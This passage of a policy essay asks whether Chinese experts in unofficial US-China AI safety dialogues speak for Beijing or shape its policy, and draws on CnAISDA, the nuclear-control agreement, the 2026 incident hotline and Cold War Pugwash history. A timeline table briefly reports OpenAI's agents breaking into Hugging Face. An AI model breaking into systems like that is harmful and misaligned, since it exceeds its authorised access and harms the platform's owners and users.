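Western officials also took part. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists UK government officials among the 24 experts who signed the Beijing statement. If serving officials from a Chinese ministry had signed it, critics would surely have cited them as proof that IDAIS was a government operation.

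### The American side

Although the talks are unofficial, American participants are often close to their government. Colin Kahl, who led the Brookings team for some of its meetings, had been under secretary of defence for policy in the Biden administration. Edelman and Hass are also former officials. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials from policy and technology offices, and it was due to review the results with officials afterwards. The anonymous former official told DefenseScoop that people like him and Shanahan can also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and that he hoped the Chinese did the same.

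The US government has used these talks to send messages of its own. Sarah Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022 in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. She says in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the administration "floated some ideas" in Track II dialogues about how to resume the military talks, then negotiated through official channels. The sanctioned-channel position attributes the same behaviour to Beijing. Beran has a stake in such dialogues as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several of them, but here she is describing her own work in government.

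Both sides also collect information. The former official assumed that every meeting included someone assigned to report on the Americans, and didn't mind, since a report through Chinese intelligence would carry the message faster. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials value official AI safety talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Governments know about even company talks, judging by an account in Il Sole 24 Ore of two meetings in Geneva in 2023 in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere talked with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions.

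| | Chinese participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials in leading roles | Fu Ying | Kahl, Edelman, Hass |
| Contact with officials beforehand | Approval rules; lists of questions that some visitors brought to US think tanks | Pentagon meeting before Thailand; White House questions for the retired officers who went to Beijing in 2023 |
| Official observers | Invited to the Brookings–Tsinghua talks | Invited to the same talks |
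| Reports afterwards | Summaries to government departments | Summaries to government departments; Pentagon meetings and informal debriefs |

The Americans follow these practices too, so the practices don't prove that the Chinese participants are spokesmen. The two groups differ in what happens to people who contradict their government, and the published accounts contain one suggestive contrast. Hass said on a podcast, under his own name, that the United States had prepared inadequately for the 2024 official talks. No Chinese participant in these accounts says anything comparable about Beijing's delegation, although the Americans were at least as unhappy with it.

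NPR's report, published a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, suggests that private conversations had become franker. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several AI dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai that summer, called them "very substantive" and said that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Shanahan said that Chinese participants were admitting for the first time that they lagged behind in some areas of AI, while insisting that the subject was too important not to discuss.

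A proud government's spokesman would not be expected to admit weakness, though doing so could also be a good way to persuade Americans to keep talking. Both witnesses attend these dialogues and believe in them. Scott Singer, whose interviews provide much of the case that Chinese experts are sincere, also convenes Track II dialogues, according to the Carnegie Endowment. He has had better opportunities than most to judge the people he meets, but he also needs them to keep attending.

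Chinese participants would risk even more than the Americans by describing pressure from officials. The Americans could tell DefenseScoop about the awkward moments, one of them anonymously, with little risk to their livelihoods. The named Chinese accounts of the Brookings talks come from people with posts at CISS, speaking at a public event or writing on their employer's website. If an official had told one of them what to say, they could not safely have mentioned it in either place.

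## Whether the experts have influenced Chinese policy

A spokesman only presents Chinese policy abroad, whereas a policy entrepreneur also brings ideas back to China. One way to tell them apart is to look for ideas that Chinese experts argued for before the government adopted them. Such ideas would be evidence against the view that the experts are spokesmen. They would be weaker evidence that the experts are semi-autonomous rather than a sanctioned channel, because a government that sends scholars abroad to collect ideas will sometimes use them. A lack of influence wouldn't show that the experts are spokesmen, since governments everywhere ignore independent scientists too.

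### Rival bids for a Chinese institute

CnAISDA is the best-documented case. Singer and colleagues, who conducted interviews and read hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, trace it to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes there, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Some of the Chinese experts who worried about such models began to want an institute of their own.

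The idea came up in public in June 2024, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to comments by Max Tegmark. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. A Shanghai group launched in July, and a Beijing institute, which Zeng later led, launched in September. That month Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a speech at the United Nations, and presented the network as roughly equivalent to the British and American institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) mentions a website from about the same time that already used CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name but listed no people or organisations.

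This looks more like lobbying than officials carrying out an order. If the leadership had decided on an institute and chosen its head, Zeng and the others would have had little reason to put up rival signs. But officials could have wanted an institute all along and let the candidates compete.

The experts had a diplomatic reason to want a Chinese AI safety institute. In November 2024 the international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco, with ten members. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina lists several possible reasons for China's absence, including bureaucratic delay, deliberate exclusion by the organisers, and fear in Beijing that China would found an institute and still not be invited.

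CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and Andrew Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris as Xi's special envoy, but the official delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*.

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions, so the government did not have to pick a single winner from the rival bidders. Zeng's Beijing institute is not a member, but his employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, is, and Zeng is one of CnAISDA's listed experts. The oddest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little record in AI. Singer and colleagues guess that it either provides administrative support or represents industry's interests.

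### A victory or a passport

CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's name is also different for foreigners, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

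Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA had been "established with government support". *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the same three researchers published in AI Frontiers that October, reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, had publicly confirmed this. Neither statement includes details of the support, which could be a ministry's active sponsorship or just permission to use the country's name.

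Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA a "significant victory" for a small group that had warned about catastrophic risks for years and now had a national platform. They also think the government supported it mainly as a "passport" to international discussions.

The text that CnAISDA presented in Paris contains evidence for both. It proposes scientific agreement on red lines and early warnings about AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing loss of control, so China could have had a respectable institute without mentioning extinction. Someone involved evidently wanted the subject included. (The English version calls for early warning "thresholds", but the Chinese version only for early warning.)

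On the other hand, the first proposal in the text makes the United Nations the central platform for AI governance, which is the government's position. The statement that Yao and Xue had signed in Venice five months earlier did not mention the UN. Xue also introduced CnAISDA in Paris as a way to implement the government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to his institute's account of the launch. The experts seem to use official language when they represent China and omit it when they sign as individuals. This fits the semi-autonomous position well, and it suggests that their IDAIS signatures are a better guide to their own views than anything CnAISDA publishes.

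The two interpretations are compatible, since the experts could get a platform while the government got a place in international discussions. But if worried experts had won real influence, CnAISDA or its members should have begun to change how Chinese companies test and release models. CnAISDA could go on holding meetings without such changes if the government mainly wanted international standing.

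### CnAISDA in 2025 and 2026

Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test. CnAISDA held well-attended panels there with foreign experts, on subjects such as how countries could verify each other's claims about AI. But by October it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. Many observers had expected the party's 2024 promise of an AI safety oversight system to lead to an institute that tested models, but it led to a body for dialogue with foreigners.

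Some members did more on their own. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a framework for managing extreme risks and tested Chinese and foreign models with software from the British institute. Foreign methods had clearly influenced the laboratory's research practice, but it did not need a change in government policy to use them.

In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting at the same conference. More than 70 people came, including science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026). Yao opened the meeting by warning about misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion", and described his Tsinghua team's work on testing advanced models. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities. According to the announcement, which lists the same eight founding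 institutions, CnAISDA, "representing China", will strengthen exchanges with institutes abroad. All the technical work described in the announcement belongs to Tsinghua or the Shanghai laboratory.

CnAISDA's members also still do the testing inside China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. CAICT was evaluating models before CnAISDA existed.

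Meanwhile, the government has built a much larger organization to pursue its international ambitions. Premier Li Qiang announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and countries signed its founding agreement a year later, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese research centre for industrial security. If Beijing had seen CnAISDA as its main route to international standing, it would probably have given CnAISDA some of that attention, or at least some staff.

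By late 2026, the worried experts had a platform but no visible control over what Chinese companies release. Gaining that platform also reduced their independence of mandate somewhat, though it did not necessarily change what they believe. Yao and Xue sign IDAIS statements as individuals, but at a CnAISDA meeting they speak for a body that claims to represent their country.

### The industry commitments of December 2024

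At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries, including the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would set risk thresholds and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Seven months later, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released a domestic version of these commitments that closely resembled the Seoul text. Seventeen Chinese companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

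The order of events and the similarity of the texts leave little doubt that a foreign idea entered China. Singer and colleagues count this as a success for the policy entrepreneurs. But the idea could have reached China without a professor, because the Seoul text was public and Zhipu had signed it.

The alliance also has its own links to the government. It is part of CAICT and works under the industry ministry's guidance. A deputy head of the ministry's science department attended the alliance's meeting in February 2026, and a former vice minister chairs its strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). CAICT had published a framework on AI security in 2018, so it had people who could adapt a foreign text without help from Yao or Xue. Companies that wanted foreign customers also had a motive to do so.

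A second version of the commitments appeared in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on extreme risks. DeepSeek did not sign it. AI Frontiers reports that by October none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul text had done what they promised in it, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. Even if Chinese experts did get this idea adopted, companies had not yet acted on it.

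### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first important agreement between the two governments about AI, and the unofficial talks plausibly deserve some of the credit. At the Brookings webinar two months later, Colin Kahl said that the Brookings–Tsinghua experts had found common ground on the same principle and were proud to see the presidents endorse it, but he didn't say that the experts had caused the endorsement.

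Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps to pay for the talks, credited them with the two presidents' agreement that a machine should never start a nuclear war. He said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The glossary came out that August, before the agreement, but it defined AI terms, and the presidents probably didn't need it to agree on this.

The principle could also have come from the American government. It was already American policy by 2022, when the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. Kahl was then the Pentagon's head of policy and could have been one of the people who brought the idea into the unofficial talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, instead credits the official talks in Geneva that May for the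 agreement.

We know more about how the dialogue could have carried the idea to Beijing than about whether it did. Xiao Qian told the webinar that the Chinese team drew on a pool of nearly 30 experts, who held their own meetings between rounds. Her centre sent summaries to government departments, and an official who wanted arguments for the agreement could have found them there. But an official who had never heard of the dialogue might have accepted the agreement anyway, since it required Xi to give up nothing he was likely to want. Few leaders would want to let another person, let alone a computer, decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

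Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, when, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations either (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Brookings–Tsinghua experts had discussed this for years, and Lu Chuanying recalled at the webinar that almost everyone in the war games had stressed keeping humans in the loop. But China's government had long publicly supported human control of weapons. The experts may have helped work out what such a promise would mean in practice, which is useful but much harder to trace than a new idea.

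### The plenum and the Politburo

The strongest signs that China's top leaders are worried about AI come from two of the party's own texts. The Third Plenum promised an AI oversight system in July 2024, and Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks" at the Politburo's study session in April 2025. Both statements came after Chinese scientists had signed warnings with foreign colleagues.

The plenum's promise was vague, and the official explanation of it does not sound much like those warnings. According to Singer and colleagues, the explanation referred to risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province connected the promise more closely with the scientists' concerns in a People's Daily article, which called for research on keeping general-purpose models safe and controllable. But he was interpreting the decision after the party had made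 it.

The Politburo had held only one earlier study session on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that the group behind CnAISDA, launched two months before, may have influenced what Xi said. But the leadership had another good reason to study AI that spring. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January and shaken global financial markets, and the company's founder had met both Li Qiang and Xi soon afterwards. A government that suddenly has a world-class AI industry will think about the risks even if academics don't advise it to.

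Scott Singer's suggestion that Xi borrowed the phrase "global public good" from the IDAIS statement in Venice is also uncertain. Xue was the lead drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions that called AI safety a global public good in July 2024, two months before Venice. Xi's speechwriters could have taken the phrase from that paper, or they may not have borrowed it at all, since Chinese leaders have used similar language for years about projects such as the Belt and Road, their programme of building infrastructure abroad.

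Xue's role in an earlier text is clearer. In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee, which Xue chaired, published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. The foreign ministry's 2023 initiative included the same demand in similar words. But Xue helped write the norms for a ministry that had appointed him, and the published text doesn't show whether he persuaded officials of something new or drafted what they already wanted.

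### Who went to Geneva

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 are one test of the experts' influence. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on chips.

Two months before the Geneva talks, senior officials in Beijing had reportedly been enthusiastic about the scientists' red lines. Yet no computer scientist led the talks, and the red lines were not their main subject. Yao, Zeng and their colleagues had some access to the government but apparently little influence over the part of it that handled the talks.

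Beijing sometimes puts academics on official delegations. DigiChina describes the Chinese group at Bletchley in 2023 as academics led by a vice minister of science and technology. The Geneva talks were different because the United States was the only other party and chips were the main grievance. One ministry may listen to scientists while another negotiates without them, so asking whether "the government" takes their advice can be misleading.

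### The talks of 2026

The May 2026 summit in Beijing reopened the official channel. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and Bessent said its aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Four weeks earlier, scientists at the IDAIS meeting in London had warned that such actors would soon be capable of some state-level cyberattacks.

The scientists may have helped to spread that fear, but Bessent had plenty of other reasons for it and probably did not need a statement from the Royal Society to worry about American banks. By May, according to Singer, the newest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had already urged banks to prepare for attacks.

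A Chinese Track II participant proposed something like the AI incident line before the Chinese or US government did so publicly. The dates come from *China-US launch AI dialogue*; Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026); and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Xiao Qian of CISS, the Tsinghua centre, proposes ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents |
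| 13–15 May | Trump visits Beijing, and the two sides agree to hold official talks on AI |
| 14 May | Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposes incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 20 September | Bessent says that the United States has proposed a notification system for AI incidents |
| 26 September | Both governments say that they have agreed to set up a channel |

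Xiao proposed an AI hotline four months before the Americans did, but it was the American proposal that succeeded. Her idea could have reached Washington through the Brookings team, whose hosts report to the US government. It could also have played no part, because rivals have set up hotlines since the Cold War and the Hugging Face attack made one for AI an obvious idea. A Chinese scholar may have influenced American policy here as much as Chinese policy, a possibility that neither supporters nor critics of the spokesman position usually consider.

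The US and Chinese teams in New York that September were trade delegations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Bessent and the US trade representative. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, has one sentence on AI, at the end, and names no scientist. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Those controls had dominated the Geneva talks, but dropping them did not bring any known safety expert to the New York meeting.

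The Tsinghua experts seem to have been outside the new official dialogue. In June CISS published a collection of essays that drew on its talks with Brookings and offered ideas for the dialogue. Sun Chenghao, one of the contributors, had suggested extending the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia. When Lim and Kok asked him about the notification system in September, he called it a possible step forward "if implemented". He sounded like an analyst who had read about the proposal, but an adviser to He Lifeng would have had to answer in much the same way.

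None of these accounts lists a Track II scientist in the Chinese delegation, but it is harder to rule out that these scientists gave advice. In January 2026 CISS hosted a forum on AI and security with nearly 30 experts, including people from the National Defense University, according to CGAIG (2026), a research centre at Fudan. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, also took part. On 13 May, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, it published an essay on AI risks that cited the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report, and Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin advised on its 2025 edition. Evidence from an international group of scientists had thus reached a think tank close to the government, but we cannot trace it from there to He Lifeng's briefing papers.

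EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. Xi's request would have pleased the scientists. It also suited China's interests, because China is slightly behind in the technology and would lose less than the United States if everyone became more careful.

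The next rounds could be a better test of the experts' influence. Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trade officials can't make that comparison alone. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, neither government had announced who would staff the incident line. If Beijing appoints people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Yao's institutes, the experts will have gained a role they lacked in Geneva, but they will also have become government representatives, at least for that purpose.

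### What the order of events can prove

Dates can rule out influence more easily than they can prove it. China's ambassador to the UN warned about AI becoming a "runaway wild horse" three months before the first IDAIS meeting, so IDAIS cannot have introduced the government to that fear. When the government repeats something the scientists said earlier, they may have influenced it, but so may others who were saying the same thing.

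How much an adopted idea tells us depends on how likely the government was to adopt it anyway. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Beijing would endorse human control of nuclear weapons without any advice from scholars, and a 95% chance with it. The endorsement is then almost as likely either way, and gives hardly any evidence of influence. Now suppose that the chance of Beijing requiring developers to spend a third of their research money on safety was 1% without the scientists and 10% with them. If it did so, the scientists' influence would become ten times as likely relative to the alternative. (These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of idea is real.)

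The ideas that have reached Chinese policy are mostly the less distinctive ones, such as human control, early warning and a way to report accidents. The scientists' more distinctive demands, such as the spending target, shutting countries out of markets for failing an audit, and a ban on superintelligence, have not. Their economic cost may be the reason. But the same pattern would appear if the government listened to its scientists only when they agreed with it.

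Researchers also tend to start with an idea that the government adopted and work backwards until they find an expert who proposed it. With enough experts making enough proposals, they will usually find one. A fairer test would list everything that Yao, Xue or Zeng proposed in, say, 2023 and count how many of those proposals had become policy three years later. It would also compare them with proposals from people who had never been to a foreign dialogue.

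Documents from inside the government would help more than further dates. A leader's pishi (written comment) on a scholar's report would show that the leader had read it, and successive drafts of a policy could show what changed afterwards. Outsiders rarely see either. CnAISDA is more convincing than the other cases because some of the steps happened in public. Chinese experts saw a foreign institution, campaigned for a Chinese version and ended up leading it, which is hard to explain if ideas only pass from the state to scholars. But CnAISDA also suited the government, which got a seat at international meetings for very little money and without placing new restrictions on Chinese companies. If a Chinese company had to delay a valuable model because these experts thought it dangerous, that would be far better evidence that officials listen to them when it is inconvenient.

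## What earlier scientist dialogues show

Cold War historians have read some internal files of the kind that observers of the AI dialogues lack. Soviet archives partly opened in the 1990s, and a smaller number of Chinese foreign ministry documents have also become available. These files show what officials told scientists to say abroad and what the scientists reported when they came home.

Much of this research concerns the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. It led 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. Many more meetings followed, and the organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had long led it.

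### The Soviet delegation

The early Soviet delegates to the Pugwash conferences were close to being spokesmen for their government. Lüscher (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, used the Soviet Pugwash committee's records and found that the Communist Party controlled who went and that the scientists travelled with written directives. In 1957 the party leadership approved three scientists and a translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

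Moscow gave the Soviet scientists 12 pages of directives for the second conference, in 1958. They were to bring up Sputnik, the satellite that had shown what Soviet rockets could do, and to insist that only the military uses of nuclear energy were dangerous. Before the third conference, Moscow told them to get the participants to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East. In *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*, Petrova (2025) likewise finds that the Soviet delegation's arguments at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow fully matched the party's guidelines.

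Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who attended Pugwash meetings, thought the Soviet delegates always represented their government's position. He considered this an advantage, because talking to them was a way to reach Soviet policymakers.

Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist and party member who led the early delegations, for example, plainly could not speak independently. At a meeting in Wales in October 1956, Russell asked him what he thought of the Hungarian uprising. Topchiev replied that he could hardly say, since he had no Soviet newspapers there and the English ones contradicted each other.

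But Topchiev also took ideas home. At the 1958 conference the physicist Leo Szilard suggested small unofficial talks between American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev and two heads of the Soviet atomic programme put the idea to Nikita Khrushchev, and the party leadership approved it that June. The talks took place in Moscow in 1960 and grew into a regular Soviet–American study group on disarmament. In 1959 Topchiev also sent the Central Committee a paper in which Szilard defended nuclear deterrence, although Soviet policy was complete disarmament. Topchiev called the paper "a cynical price list of cities" and advised against publishing it, but the leaders still received Szilard's argument.

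The scientists wrote the reports in the Soviet files for the people who decided whether they could travel again. Lüscher notes that in them the scientists stressed how faithfully they had followed the party line and how useful the meetings were for propaganda. A scientist who had strayed from the directives over dinner would have left that out. The archives therefore probably make the scientists look more obedient than they were, although nobody can say by how much.

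### Influence in Moscow

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, did the pioneering archival research on whether these dialogues changed Soviet policy. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he concluded that activists and scientists working across borders "at times played a crucial role". They brought information and ideas into a closed society and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones.

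Evangelista recalls in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that Soviet scientists did not at first accept the American theory that missile defences could make war more likely. In that theory, each side is safe only while the other knows that an attack would bring a devastating reply. A country that could shoot down the missiles fired in reply might be tempted to strike first. The Americans at Pugwash worked hard to persuade their Soviet colleagues, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

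This is better evidence of influence than agreement on something Moscow already wanted, because the Soviet scientists had to change their minds. But it doesn't show that they persuaded their leaders. A government could accept limits on missile defence simply because the systems were expensive and worked badly.

Evangelista's sources have the opposite bias from the travel reports. He found a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group particularly valuable, but its author wanted the government to keep supporting the group and so had reason to exaggerate its achievements. Evangelista also said that the archives held less than one might hope, according to the interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Physics Today's *Unarmed Forces*, a review of his book, calls his argument powerful but warns that crediting peace-minded scientists with changing Soviet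 policy invites a charge of revisionism.

Historians still disagree about how much scientists contributed to the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. Carola Sachse, in the same volume as Lüscher, credits contacts made through Pugwash with helping to keep the talks going until the ban was agreed. Zuoyue Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, writes that historians generally give the main credit to John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev, who rethought the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis. But he also writes that scientists clarified how to monitor a ban and calmed Kennedy's "vague fears" about its risks.

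Politics also constrained Western scientists. In 1960 several Americans withdrew from the planned conference in Moscow because they feared attacks at home during the presidential campaign, and the organisers had to postpone it. Topchiev assured them that Moscow held Pugwash in the highest regard, which made them more nervous. The State Department also forbade some government advisers to pursue contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

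Even technical opinions followed national interests. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist, led the US side in official 1959 talks in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests in space. He noticed that whenever the experts disagreed, the Soviets thought verification would be easier than the Americans did. Each side's view was the one its government wanted to hear. This could have happened without anyone giving the American scientists orders.

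### Seismometers near a Soviet test site

The scientists' most concrete success came from a 1986 agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who took part, describe what happened in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*.

The 1963 treaty had banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, because the two sides could not agree on how to detect cheating there. Seismometers register underground explosions, but they also register earthquakes. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviets could make an explosion look 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge cavern. The Soviet government was deeply suspicious of demands for frequent inspections on its territory.

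Listening at higher frequencies helped seismologists distinguish small nuclear tests from earthquakes. In 1979 an array of seismometers in Norway recorded a distant earthquake and a Soviet nuclear test of only half a kiloton within about a minute of each other. The earthquake dominated the record at low frequencies, but the explosion stood out as a sharp spike at higher ones. Instruments close to the test site could do even better, but they would have to be on Soviet soil.

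Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but Ronald Reagan declined. Two months later Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who was vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a close adviser to Gorbachev, proposed a private laboratory for detecting nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he told a conference in Copenhagen.

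Velikhov did need his government's permission. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the NRDC proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around the main nuclear test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Velikhov spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking the government's approval before signing. No academy could have let foreigners set up instruments near a nuclear test site on its own authority. The Americans also needed their government's permission to ship the seismometers and to use federal land in Nevada, and the NRDC chairman's connections in the Reagan administration sped this up.

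American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations. They put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. They and their Soviet colleagues later set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carried vibrations, so they could estimate the size of a nuclear test from its signal.

The agreement was valuable because it needed the Soviet government's permission. If Velikhov had signed a statement that a test ban could be verified, Americans would have learned only what he thought, or what he wanted them to think. To let the seismologists in, the government had to give up some of the secrecy it had protected for decades. A government that meant to test in secret, or that would never tolerate inspection, had good reason to refuse, so the Soviet government's consent was evidence about the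 government itself. Americans could use that evidence, and later the stations' records, without having to decide whether Velikhov was sincere.

Velikhov's closeness to Gorbachev made it possible to bring seismometers into the Soviet Union. A dissident physicist would have been more independent but could not have done this.

The three participants report a dramatic effect in Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American nuclear tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets also refrained. The Senate supported a halt only six years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996 but has still not entered into force.

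Gorbachev also conceded less than it seemed, because he had already stopped testing and the first stations had no Soviet tests to record that summer. He wanted the world to notice his restraint, and the scientists gave him a way to prove it. They probably would not have succeeded with a leader who wanted to keep testing.

Velikhov later arranged more such visits. In 1987 he took American congressmen to a radar in Siberia that the US government said violated the missile defence treaty. They concluded that it was for early warning rather than for directing a battle, but the treaty did not allow an early-warning radar in that location either. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government began to tear the radar down. Although the visit was intended to reassure foreigners, it is hard to dismiss as propaganda because it gave them a close look at something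 embarrassing to the Soviet government.

### Zhou Peiyuan and China's withdrawal

China took part in Pugwash from the start through one man, Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University. He attended the first conference, was the only Chinese participant at two others, and led a delegation to Moscow in 1960. The historian Gordon Barrett tells Zhou's story in *Minding the Gap* (2020). Foreign affairs officials selected Zhou, prepared him for each conference and debriefed him afterwards.

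By September 1960 officials in Beijing had turned against Pugwash. They thought Soviet, American and British interests dominated it and that it was harder to influence than other international bodies. They sent Zhou to Moscow that November mainly to appear friendly with the Soviet Union. Zhou endorsed their view in writing, though Barrett (2022) suspects he was going along with the politics of the time. China then stayed away for 25 years. In *‘Friends and Comrades, We Fight against Imperialism’*, Barrett calls 1960 a turning point for Chinese scientific outreach in general and attributes it to changes abroad and in domestic politics.

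Western scientists kept trying to bring the Chinese back. In 1965 Dorothy Hodgkin, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Oxford with friends in China, helped plan a discreet meeting in Ghana that would not carry the Pugwash name. A coup overthrew Ghana's government in February 1966 and ended the plan. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed even without the coup, since the Americans wanted to discuss Vietnam and China's first atomic bomb.

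In 1977 Hodgkin wrote to Zhou encouraging him to attend a conference, and Zhou replied that he was too busy to go abroad that year. Barrett sees signs that officials had a hand in the reply. Zhou did travel soon afterwards, and in 1979 he hoped to meet the secretary-general of Pugwash while he was in Italy. The meeting fell through, and his daughter remembered his disappointment. He finally returned to the conferences in 1985, in Brazil, and helped to organise one in Beijing in 1991. The Federation of American Scientists, whose delegation he received in Beijing, described him as still very active at 83.

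Zhou's career is stronger evidence for the sanctioned-channel position than anything in the public record of the AI dialogues. The state opened the channel when it was useful, closed it when it no longer was, and reopened it after its foreign policy had changed. The internal documents give reasons for the closure that had nothing to do with Zhou's wishes. Yet he seems to have cared about Pugwash throughout. He could be sincere and still have no say in whether he attended, and Andrew Yao's colleagues abroad should keep in mind that the same may be true of Yao.

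### Panofsky in Beijing

In May 1988 Panofsky went to Beijing to advise on a particle accelerator. He also hoped to start a dialogue on nuclear arms control on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. The committee had been holding such talks with Soviet scientists. The presidents of the US and Chinese academies had arranged for him to meet a Chinese group, but he didn't know who would come.

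When Panofsky saw the list of names for the meeting, he called it "somewhat frightening" in his diary. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons project, was at the top, and the list included others who worked directly on the bomb. Several had studied in the United States in the 1940s. Zhu did not attend, but Panofsky thought the meeting went extremely well.

Someone in Beijing had evidently decided to send people who knew how the weapons worked, not diplomats as in Geneva in 2024.

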